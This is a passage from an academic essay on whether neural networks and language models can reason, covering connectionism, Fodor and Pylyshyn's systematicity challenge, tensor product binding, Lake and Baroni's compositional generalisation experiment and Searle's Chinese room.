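Classicists treat neurons as merely the hardware that carries out symbolic rules. In 1988 Paul Smolensky, another member of the parallel distributed processing group, proposed instead that the exact laws of intuitive thought apply to the activity of many small units, most of which stand for nothing we have a word for. Under this "subsymbolic" thesis, rules about whole concepts describe the same process only approximately, as Newton's laws do for objects that really obey quantum mechanics. Smolensky made an exception for conscious rule-following, such as working through a recipe.

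One of Smolensky's examples was a network that answered questions about a simple circuit with a battery and two resistors in series. If the second resistance rises and the battery and first resistance stay the same, the current falls, the voltage across the first resistor falls, and the voltage across the second one rises. A physics student might derive these answers one by one from Ohm's law. The network instead contained many small "soft" constraints and settled into the state that best satisfied them. Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, it always gave the answers that follow from Ohm's law. With too little time or an inconsistent problem, it gave the best compromise it could find, whereas a system that applied strict rules might have given no answer.

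In this view, the laws of physics describe the network's competence, although the network doesn't use them to compute its answers. The thesis also fits the fact that people's reasoning often becomes less reliable without failing altogether. But it needs an account of how patterns of activity can have parts, and Smolensky developed a technique called tensor products to provide one.

Paul Churchland, a philosopher of neuroscience, offered a geometrical version of the same idea, which his former doctoral student Matthew Brown summarises in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026). The activity of a layer with 100 units is a list of 100 numbers, or a point in a 100-dimensional space. Training arranges this space into a map on which similar things lie close together. In a network that classifies faces as male or female, for example, typical male and female faces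 occupy two regions, and ambiguous faces lie near the border. For Churchland, concepts are such regions, and thinking consists of transforming one point into another. A network makes an uncertain inference when it produces an accurate output from an incomplete input, such as a partly hidden face.

Brown argues that many people deny that language models reason because they assume that reasoning is a sentence-like process. If Churchland is right, reasoning is the transformation of points in a suitable space. But transforming points cannot be enough by itself, because every neural network does that, including one that has memorised its training examples. Churchland's view is most plausible as the claim that a network reasons when its transformations follow a map that is accurate beyond the examples it was trained on. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition had such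 a map once it placed the numbers on a circle, but not while it was still memorising sums.

### Step-by-step thought

Settling into a state or completing a pattern happens quickly and all at once, but a proof or a long calculation proceeds in steps, with each result feeding into the next. Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton addressed this problem in a chapter of the 1986 volumes. They started from three things people do well: recognising patterns, predicting how the world will respond to an action, and manipulating their surroundings.

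Few people can multiply 47 by 36 in a single mental step. On paper, a person sees the 7 above the 6, recalls 42, writes a 2 and carries the 4. These new marks prompt another easy step, and the process continues until the person has written 282 and 1,410 and added them to get 1,692. Each step requires only recognising a familiar pattern and responding to it. The notation holds the intermediate results, and its layout ensures that these local steps lead to a correct answer.

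According to the chapter, people can then learn to do without the paper by imagining it. Similarly, a network that has learned to predict how the page will look after each action can use its prediction as input in place of the real page. The researchers demonstrated this idea with noughts and crosses. They connected a network that chose moves to another that predicted the opponent's replies, so that the two networks could run through a game without an opponent.

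According to the theory, serial reasoning is a learned skill that draws on a culture's notations, which explains why long calculations are so much harder without paper. The theory doesn't explain all reasoning, though. Apes can infer where food is, although they have no notation to imagine, and whoever invented long multiplication could not have learned it from a teacher.

Reasoning models do something similar when they use their own chain of thought as input. Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that these models learned reasoning as a behaviour, by imitating people's worked solutions and then refining the imitation. Kempt and Lavie count the result as a form of reasoning, but a brittle one because the models lack common sense and experience of the world.

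### The argument from brains

The connectionist version of the argument from brains can now be stated more fully:

1. People reason, and their brains carry out the processes that this takes.
2. Those processes consist of the activity of a network of neurons.
3. An artificial network can compute whatever the neurons compute when a person reasons.
4. Anything that computes this in the right way is reasoning.
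5. Therefore, some possible artificial network reasons.

Almost everyone accepts the first premise, although some philosophers would insist that only the whole person reasons. The second leaves out the astrocytes and diffusing chemicals that Cao emphasises, so a defender must either show that reasoning doesn't depend on them or include them in the third premise as further things to compute. McCulloch and Pitts proved the third premise for their idealised neurons. For more realistic neurons, it rests on later theorems showing that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs to any desired accuracy. The fourth premise is functionalism, and those who think reasoning requires a grasp of reasons will reject it.

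Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is only an existence claim. It doesn't specify the network's size or wiring, or imply that a transformer could be such a network or that predicting text could produce one. An argument about actual systems needs a further premise, that a feasible training process can find a network of the right kind. Many sceptics concentrate on this premise. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts objections to language models by the kind of computational limit they rely on, and finds that a surprisingly large number are based on doubts about learnability.

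Brains also offer some support for the extra premise, because they acquire abilities by changing their connections. But a baby's brain begins with a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. An engineer starting from random weights has to make up for the lack of that structure with a well-chosen design, more data, or both.

For decades, according to Millière, neural networks often did worse than symbolic programs, until larger datasets, faster computers and better training techniques made deep networks practical. Sripada (2026), in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, calls language models an existence proof of one way open-ended, context-sensitive language can arise. They support the connectionist case more directly than the brain does, because they are artificial networks that people trained. They also undermine Jerry Fodor's pessimism about general-purpose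 reasoning, which he thought science might never explain because any thought might bear on any other. Sripada grants that building a system is different from understanding it, but researchers can inspect and alter a working system in ways they cannot with a person.

### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the psychologist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues think they have proved that the extra premise is false. They accept that cognition is a kind of computation, so they don't dispute the existence claim. Quoting Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", they object to the step from what is possible to what is feasible.

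Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and the ways people behave in them. She wants a program A, no longer than some limit, that behaves in a roughly human way. The standard is very low. If B is the set of possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation s, the program must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

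Here n is the length of the description of a situation, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but not too quickly. If there are ten possible behaviours and two are human-like, random choice succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to find such a program with non-negligible probability. Her data contain no errors, a suitable program certainly exists, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented.

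Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the task is still intractable, meaning that no method can do it in time that grows only polynomially with n, such as n². When n is 100, n² is 10,000, whereas the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

The proof links Dr. Ingenia's task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples of inputs labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to tell which is true. Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that this is intractable. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could feed it the samples, test the resulting program on fresh samples, and repeat this several times. If the best program clearly beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second would. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible,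 so Dr. Ingenia can have no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future will be a "decoy" that may look human in casual tests but will fail rigorous ones. They apply this to reasoning as well as cognition as a whole, because people can reason about an unlimited range of situations.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a gap in the argument. The method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives it samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which could follow any pattern that a computer can efficiently generate. A method could be very good at learning human behaviour and still fail on those samples. The proof therefore works only if Dr. Ingenia's method must learn every such pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s to be infeasible.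 For example, a child who can learn any human language could not learn to predict the output of a well-designed cipher.

Guerzhoy also points out that the proof would apply equally to recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Networks do learn this task, and Sutskever helped build the one that made the breakthrough in 2012. The proof would even apply to telling dark images from bright ones. Real photographs are highly structured, and a network whose design suits that structure can learn from them even though it would fail on arbitrary data. Human behaviour, such as chess players making legal moves, is structured too.

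One might try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out many kinds of algorithms, perhaps including unlearnable ones. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper for this. If the data include what they write down, the learning problem may become much easier. We would expect this from the 1986 account of long multiplication, in which each written step is simple.

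The objection succeeds, but it leaves the extra premise neither proved nor refuted, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is learnable. The later paper adds that physical processes on Earth have already produced organisms that use language. If producing them is intractable, then either an extraordinarily unlikely event happened here, or P ≠ NP, the standard assumption behind intractability results, is wrong. (P ≠ NP means, roughly, that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve.) This is a reason to doubt that making reasoners is intractable, though evolution had an easier task than Dr. Ingenia, because it only had to produce some creature that could survive, while she has to match the behaviour of a particular species.

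Someone who only wants a network to reason doesn't need it to match human behaviour either. A network that never made a mistake about who is braver than whom would behave unlike people but would be no worse at reasoning.

Kempt and Lavie accept the proof but argue that models which can correct their own mistakes may have more substantial abilities than it suggests. This reply is less convincing, because van Rooij and colleagues expect decoys to be impressive. Answering them on their own terms requires finding a flaw in the proof or showing that the models' abilities survive rigorous tests.

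### Abilities that appear suddenly

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of abilities that emerge abruptly in larger models, including multi-digit arithmetic, and noted that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance on arithmetic improved smoothly as models grew.

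Van Rooij and colleagues cite this reply as an example of closer examination refuting an impressive claim. But the reply refuted only the claim that the improvement was sudden, since the larger models did get more sums right.

Later work suggests that the choice of scoring explains only some of the jumps. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss, or how badly they predicted text, rather than by their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, then improved, even with continuous scores. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. That year Charlie Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning, or extra training on a particular task, makes the improvement appear in weaker models. This let them predict, in some cases, when an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times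 as much computation.

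## The classical objection: reasoning needs symbols with parts

A network could gain many abilities through training and still have strange gaps. It might work out that Mary is braver than Michael but fail when the names are swapped. Classicists hold that minds don't have gaps like this, and that connectionism can't explain why. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made this case in 1988, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, and connectionists are still trying to answer it.

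Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed with their opponents that minds contain representations, but disagreed about whether connectionist representations have the right kind of parts. Their simplest illustration compares two machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. Since the expression "A and B" contains "A", the machine only has to copy part of it. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" that excites another node labelled "A". No part of the "A and B" node stands for A. The labels are only for human readers, and changing them would not change what the machine does.

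A node in this sense may be a pattern of activity over many units, but Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this made no difference to their argument. A pattern consists of units, but it has constituents only if some of its parts have meanings that combine into the meaning of the whole. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (Lormand, 1991) defends their argument as applied to networks that use one unit per thought, but finds that Fodor and Pylyshyn say almost nothing to justify extending it to distributed patterns.

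### What symbols with parts explain

People can understand an unlimited range of sentences, at least in principle. "This is the cow that chased the dog that bit the cat" is easy to follow, and one could always add another animal. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this ability productivity. A finite brain can have it by repeatedly applying the same rules to build complex representations out of simpler ones. Rumelhart and McClelland doubted that productivity was essential to human thought, because people get lost in sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that these sentences overload memory, and that people often do better with more time or a pencil and paper. But nobody has ever understood infinitely many sentences, so a connectionist can refuse to accept that people have an unlimited ability. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore rely more on an argument that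 doesn't assume it.

Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this systematicity. Someone who had memorised an English phrase book might know how to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" but not "Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat", whereas a native speaker who can say either sentence can say both. They expect the same of animals without language. It would be odd if an animal could learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

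Inference is systematic too. A mind that infers P from "P and Q" also infers it from "P and Q and R". Nobody draws such conclusions only from premises with an odd number of parts or only from those learned on a particular day.

If thoughts are structures of symbols, a system that can build "John loves the girl" should also be able to build "the girl loves John", because the two have the same parts and the same form. One operation can also detach a statement from any number of others joined to it by "and". In a network with a node for each thought, by contrast, each connection has its own weight, which training sets according to the examples it includes. The network can therefore have a strong connection from "P and Q and R" to P without having one from "P and Q" to P. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare such a network to a list. Any collection of items can be a list, so if minds were lists, any collection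 of thoughts could be a mind.

The parts must also keep their meanings from one thought to the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example is that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" stood for a different relation in each premise, the conclusion would not follow. Smolensky had suggested that a concept's representation varies with its context, and that the variants only resemble one another. But it is hard to say what kind of resemblance would make the inference valid. If both relations only had to be transitive, it would also be valid to argue that turtles are slower than Ferraris because turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris.

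The comparison with a list doesn't fit some networks. Hinton's family-tree network, for example, used the same hidden units for both families. Sharing units makes gaps less likely but doesn't rule them out, and Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a theory that explains why minds never have them.

### The dilemma

A connectionist could decide to build only networks that can represent "the girl loves John" whenever they can represent "John loves the girl". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that nature must have some mechanism for producing only minds of this kind, and that the only known candidate was a system of symbols with parts. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) restates the dilemma this creates for connectionists. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of how minds are organised. If it explains systematicity by having networks implement a language of thought,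 it isn't an alternative to classicism.

A network implements a symbol system the way a computer's circuits run a program. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a VAX, a common computer of the time, is also a network of elements that change state when they receive enough excitation, yet it stores and transforms symbols. They did not object to connectionists studying how neurons might do the same.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network could implement a classical mind, so if training produced a network that implemented a symbol system, it could reason by their standards. They denied that a network could have a mind like ours without implementing such a system. The dilemma therefore does not refute the existence claim in the argument from brains, though it may refute connectionism as a distinct theory of reasoning.

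### Behaving systematically and explaining why

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, use a tiny language to show what sort of explanation classicists want. It has exactly four sentences:

aRa, aRb, bRa, bRb

If a is Ann, b is Bill and R is "loves", these four sentences cover every way the two could love themselves or each other. A network could store them as a list of unanalysed items, which is probably the most efficient method for such a small language. Its behaviour would then be perfectly systematic, because no combination would be missing.

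Suppose every mind that speaks this language has all four sentences. The list doesn't explain this, since a list of three is equally possible. To explain it, we have to break the sentences down into two names and a relation, R. If either name can go on either side of R, there must be exactly four sentences.

A network could therefore pass every behavioural test and still leave Fodor and Pylyshyn's question unanswered. But we don't have to answer that question to decide whether a particular network reasons. On permissive accounts, a network reasons if it combines premises by a general procedure, even if slightly different training would have left it with gaps.

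Some philosophers have looked for an explanation outside the architecture of the mind. Lormand considers an insect with only four thoughts: that warm food, cold food, warm water or cold water is near. Evolution could have given it all four directly, without symbols. But people have vast numbers of thoughts, which differ from person to person and can't all be innate. Evolution would have had to supply a general mechanism for producing them, and classicists say this mechanism is a language of thought.

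Other philosophers say that systematicity needs no explanation because it is part of what "thought" means. On this view, a state without the related abilities would not count as the thought that Mary loves John. Lormand replies by calling such isolated states "pseudothoughts". The original question then becomes why people have so many thoughts and no pseudothoughts.

Learning gives connectionists a more promising answer. Storing four sentences as a list is easy, but with 1,000 names there are a million sentences of the form aRb. A network with limited capacity that trains on a sample of them will probably do better if it represents each name once and reuses that representation. Systematicity would then be a very likely result of the task's demands, though not a guaranteed one.

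Classical systems don't strictly guarantee it either. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that one could write a grammar in which a may appear only before R and b only after it, so that the system could represent aRb but not bRa. But they argue that such a grammar needs an extra restriction, whereas the simplest symbolic system has no gaps. Having the simpler explanation is a real advantage for classicism, but connectionists could try to show that training also favours systems without gaps.

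### Binding with tensor products

To represent "Ann loves Bill", a network has to bind each person to the right role. Activating its representations of Ann, Bill, lover and beloved all at once isn't enough, because the same four would be active for "Bill loves Ann". Hinton had suggested using separate representations for Ann-as-lover and Ann-as-beloved. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that if these have no parts in common, a network could have one and lack the other.

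Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, showed how to build Ann-as-lover from reusable parts. Each person and each role has a vector. To bind a person to a role, the network multiplies every number in the person's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result is called an outer product, or tensor product, written ⊗. The network then adds the bindings together.

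Suppose the vectors are:

Ann = (1, 2)  Bill = (3, 1)  lover = (1, 1)  beloved = (1, −1)

Each binding needs four units, one for each pair of numbers:

| Numbers multiplied | Ann ⊗ lover | Bill ⊗ beloved | Sum: Ann loves Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's first × role's first | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Person's first × role's second | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Person's second × role's first | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Person's second × role's second | 2 | −1 | 1 |

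The four units have the activities 4, −2, 3 and 1. For "Bill loves Ann" they would be 4, 2, 3 and −1, so the network can distinguish the two thoughts.

It can also recover who plays each role. To find the lover, it multiplies each pair of activities by the lover vector, (1, 1), adds the results and divides by 2, which is the vector's squared length:

(4 × 1 + −2 × 1) / 2 = 1
(3 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 2

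The answer is (1, 2), which is Ann. The beloved vector, (1, −1), gives Bill:

(4 × 1 + −2 × −1) / 2 = 3
(3 × 1 + 1 × −1) / 2 = 1

Every unit helps represent both people, yet the network can recover each of them exactly. Smolensky proved that this is always possible if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The calculation is simpler here because the role vectors are at right angles. When they aren't, the network needs a separately calculated vector for each role, or its answer about the lover will include part of Bill's vector. Two numbers per role allow only two independent roles, so adding a third person in a third role would make exact recovery impossible. Bindings can also be nested, as in "Carol thinks that Ann loves Bill", but each level multiplies the number of units.

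Smolensky wanted the representations to have a symbolic structure but the processing to still consist of soft constraints, as in the circuit network. He did not want merely to run a symbolic program on a network, which would produce systems that were faster and more tolerant of damage but "just as brittle".

### Whether the constituents are really there

Fodor and his colleague Brian McLaughlin objected in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991) that a constituent such as Ann's vector is not actually present in the network and so can't cause anything. When someone writes "Ann loves Bill", the word "Ann" is on the page and can affect whoever reads it. The network contains only the activities 4, −2, 3 and 1, though one can calculate Ann's vector from them. The same activities can also be analysed in other ways. If the role vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vectors bound to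 them would be (4, 3) and (−2, 1), which represent neither Ann nor Bill.

Connectionists can reply that the rest of the network determines which analysis is right. Suppose one later unit adds half of the first activity to half of the second, and another does the same with the third and fourth. Their activities will be 1 and 2, which is Ann's vector. If Carol replaces Ann as the lover, their activities will change to Carol's vector, but replacing Bill won't change them. What the network does next can therefore depend on who the lover is. Guarini also defends Smolensky in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, using a split-level architecture in which symbols describe the structure of the representations while numerical processes cause the network's behavior.

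This answers the claim that the constituents make no difference. It doesn't show that they are constituents in the classical sense, because the network has no separate token of "Ann" until it extracts one. For a functionalist, that hardly matters as long as changing a premise changes the conclusions that depend on it.

Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that Smolensky had shown only that a network can be systematic, but needed to explain why minds must be systematic. An engineer could build a similar network that represents "Ann loves Bill" but not "Bill loves Ann". Hadley observes that if they are right, it is doubtful whether any existing connectionist system would do better. But their demand seems too strong, because the grammar with the extra restriction shows that symbols with parts don't make systematicity necessary either.

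The dispute went on for years. In *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), Lars Niklasson and Tim van Gelder wrote that they knew of no major classicist who had conceded in print that connectionists had met the challenge. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor described Smolensky's vectors as encoding classical trees, the branching diagrams that show a sentence's structure, and argued that Smolensky's solution still didn't work. Lormand thinks tensor products do have syntactic structure, which would make Smolensky's network a new kind of language of thought. That would weaken connectionism as a rival to classicism but support the claim that networks can reason.

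### Lake and Baroni's experiment

Smolensky built the binding operation into the network. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) instead tried to produce systematic behaviour by training an ordinary transformer. They concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

Their task was to translate made-up words into rows of coloured circles. Some words named colours, and others were instructions. If "dax" means red and "dax fep" means three red circles, for instance, "fep" probably means "three times". Someone who then learns that "zup" means yellow should answer "zup fep" with three yellow circles, even though they have never seen "zup" combined with another word. Another instruction placed one colour on both sides of another, and a third reversed the order of two groups.

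Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 examples and asked them to translate 10 new phrases. They compared the answers with those of a network trained by a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. During training, the network received a long series of small problems, each with its own words and rules. It received the examples and the question together as a single input. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the weights, so the network had to infer the meanings of the words from the input alone.

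| Result | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers when the row was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave each word exactly one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The network achieved these results when it sampled its answers in proportion to the probabilities it assigned them. When it always gave its most probable answer, the best training run scored 100 per cent. Lake and Baroni also tested the method on the parts of two standard benchmarks that involve new words and new combinations of words, and the networks made errors less than 1 per cent of the time.

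The close match with human accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni deliberately included wrong answers in the training, of the kinds people had given and in about the same proportions. A symbolic model that followed the correct rules, but with lapses based on people's biases, predicted the human answers about equally well. The network did better than this model in another experiment, in which 29 people guessed the meanings of phrases without seeing any examples. More important for the systematicity debate, the network could combine a new word with instructions correctly, although nobody had built symbols or rules into it.

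### Where the network failed

Goodale and Mascarenhas first object that this is evidence only about behaviour. Lake and Baroni do not explain why their training should guarantee systematicity, or what produces it when it appears. Goodale and Mascarenhas then tested whether the network's behaviour was systematic. They used a version that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, so human-like mistakes deliberately included in the training could not explain any failures.

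They kept the original examples but replaced the question with 100 randomly generated phrases, and tried each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

The network often failed on a phrase that might be translated into English as "red surround blue after blue thrice". "Red surround blue" means red, blue, red, and "after" puts the three blues from "blue thrice" in front, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network could handle the same phrase when all three colour words were "blue", but when the first was "red", it was right for only 46 per cent of the assignments.

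Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the fixed order of the examples might be the cause. When they shuffled the examples, accuracy rose to 64 per cent, or 86 per cent if one also accepts an answer based on a different grouping of the words. But a systematic learner's accuracy shouldn't depend on the order of the examples or on the colours. In the original order, the network was right 62 per cent of the time when the new colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow.

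Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the meaning of "thrice" to other numbers of repetitions. In training, every rule had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, although it did worse as the number rose. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times or just once, even when the correct answer was among the examples and it only had to copy it. A new network trained without any rules of length four could not reliably learn the missing length.

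According to Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, the failure at nine may be partly due to the set-up, which allowed the network to produce at most eight circles. That limit can't explain the failures at one and four. Limited memory can't explain them either, since repeating a colour once is the easiest version of the task.

Woydt and colleagues also found that 179 of the 200 validation problems used combinations of rules that had already appeared in training, if the particular words and colours are ignored. The network may therefore have memorised patterns of rules and only had to work out how the words fitted them. On the three problems where it did worst, it was right 41, 52 and 54 per cent of the time. In one of them it repeatedly treated the word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice". This evidence is weaker, because they seem to have tested the version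 that Lake and Baroni trained to make some human-like errors.

Together, these tests show that the network had learned a procedure that was more general than memorised answers but still depended on details of its training. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude more broadly that current networks with generic architectures neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity. Their experiments support the claim about behaviour only for one kind of small network, trained on one artificial task. They also cite Lake and Baroni's finding that GPT-4, a large language model from 2023, got 58 per cent on the task. That score is far above chance, though well short of perfect, for a model with no special training in the task. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that language models trained on large amounts of text also come to generalise compositionally in this way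 from examples in their input. Whether such models contain anything like symbols is a separate question, and Woydt and colleagues cite research that found symbol-like circuits in some of them.

### How systematic people are

Some connectionists reply that Fodor and Pylyshyn exaggerated how systematic people are. Lake and Baroni's participants got about one answer in five wrong, even though the task had only three instructions. *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* found that when people learned to match coloured shapes with locations, their success with new combinations depended on which examples they saw and in what order. Networks initially failed under some conditions where people succeeded, but the researchers adapted them to match human performance.

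Classicists answer that these mistakes are failures of performance, and that people's competence is systematic. This is reasonable, but connectionists can say the same of networks. To judge when this defence applies, researchers need to know whether the mistakes go away when an obstacle is removed, as people's mistakes with long sentences often do when they have more time. Researchers also need to give people and networks the same tests. Goodale and Mascarenhas, for example, did not test people. They expect that people who had seen a colour repeated three times and five times would have no trouble with four, which seems very likely.

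The modern case for a language of thought relies less on perfect systematicity. In *The Best Game in Town* (2023), Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum describe six properties that tend to occur together in language-like representations, including separable constituents, logical operators such as "not" and "or", and a predicate-argument structure, as in "loves(Ann, Bill)". They argue that experiments have found such properties in perception, in infants and animals, and in adult reasoning. For instance, people can forget an object's colour but remember its orientation, which suggests that visual memory stores the two features in separate parts of a representation. Infants who can't yet talk also seem to reason by elimination.

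Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum accept that minds also use other formats, such as images and associations, so occasional unsystematic behaviour doesn't refute their view. Nothing in their list of six properties excludes a neural network. One of the properties is role-filler independence, which means that Ann is represented in the same way whether she is the lover or the beloved. Smolensky's network has this property by design. Lake and Baroni's network seems to have acquired it only partly, since its accuracy depended on which colour filled the role.

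## The objection that computing is not grasping reasons

Suppose training gave a network everything a classicist wants: a reusable symbol for each person, a role for each symbol, and a general rule for comparisons. The network could then derive "Mary is braver than Michael" much as a logic program does. John Searle would still deny that its computations made it understand the conclusion, and by Paul Boghossian's standard it might not have inferred the conclusion.

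### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, replied with a thought experiment. He imagines sitting in a locked room, knowing no Chinese, with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules identify the characters only by their shapes and specify which ones to hand back in response to others. Unknown to him, the batches contain stories and questions, and the characters he hands back are answers as good as a native speaker's. By following the rules he is running a program, but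 he understands none of the stories. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand them either.

Ten years later, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) set the argument out in steps:

1. Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents, since thoughts are about things.
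3. Manipulating symbols according to their form is not enough to give them meaning.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough to have a mind.

The Chinese room supports the third step. However, Searle thinks that brains are machines and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think. For all anyone knows, even one made of silicon might. Searle could therefore accept that some artificial network reasons, but he would attribute its reasoning to its physical powers, not its computations.

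The most popular objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system of person, rule book and characters understands Chinese. Searle answers by imagining that he memorises the rule book and does all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders can say that the memorised program forms a second system in Searle's head, separate from the one that understands English. Searle replies that the only reason to credit this second system with understanding is that it has the right inputs, outputs and program. By that standard, we might have to credit stomachs with understanding too, since they can also be described as processing information.

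Searle is right that good answers don't prove understanding, because Blockhead would give them too. But the memorisation story assumes that Searle would understand whatever any system in his head understood, and functionalists needn't accept this. The states that carry the hamburger story would have no effect on his English conversation, beliefs or plans, so a functionalist would expect him to say he understood nothing, whether or not the second system understood the story. Functionalists can also deny that the stomach understands anything, because it has no states that combine as premises do.

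The brain-simulator reply is closer to the subject of neural networks. In it, a program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story. Searle responds with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge system of water pipes, each connection corresponding to a synapse. The right answers come out, but Searle holds that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He concludes that the program copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's power to produce thoughts. This example is less convincing than the original room, because a brain would not look as if it understood anything either if someone watched it one synapse at a time.

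### The Chinese gym and the luminous room

*Scientific American* published Searle's 1990 article alongside *Could a Machine Think?*, a reply by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990). The Churchlands thought that neural networks escaped Searle's argument because they transform patterns of activity and don't basically work by applying rules to symbols. Searle disagreed, since a serial computer can compute anything that a parallel one can. He imagined a Chinese gym, a hall full of people who speak only English and do the work of a network's units and connections. The gym could answer questions in Chinese, though nobody in it would know the language.

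Searle seems right that if the Chinese room argument refutes the claim that computation is enough for understanding, it does so for neural networks too. A language model usually runs as a long series of multiplications and additions, which a person with enough time could do on paper.

The gym adds little to Searle's argument, however. The Churchlands point out that no neuron understands English, though a whole brain does. They also calculate that simulating a brain's 10¹¹ neurons, with about 10³ connections each, would require at least 10¹⁴ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They would presume that such a system could think if it copied the brain's connections faithfully. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, also considers Searle's extension of the argument to connectionism fallacious.

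The Churchlands object mainly to the third step of Searle's argument. They compare his reasoning to a hypothetical objection to James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic might have said that waving a magnet in a dark room produces electromagnetic waves but leaves the room dark, so such waves can't be enough for light. In fact, the room stays dark because the magnet moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, to produce waves that eyes can detect. The Churchlands agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. But they deny that an imagined room can show that manipulating symbols could never amount to understanding, especially while people know so little about what understanding is.

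Searle answered that the two cases differ because electromagnetic waves have physical effects that explain what light does, whereas symbols considered only as symbols have none. He also argued that nothing about the shuffling itself makes one interpretation of the characters correct. He might treat them as moves in a chess game, while someone looking in through the window might treat them as predictions about the stock market.

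The point about physical effects is weak, because the symbols in a running computer are physical states, and functionalists are interested in how those states affect one another. The chess example is a stronger objection, because if the same organisation could fit hamburgers, chess or shares, something besides organisation must determine which subject the states are about.

### How a network's states could be about the world

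One candidate for what determines a state's meaning is the history that produced it. Suppose flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, but a bee occasionally triggers it too. Millière and Buckner use this example to explain why a theory of representation has to allow for mistakes. If a state represented whatever triggered it, the frog's state would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. If evolution selected the state because it helped frogs catch flies, the state represents flies, and it misrepresents the bee as a fly.

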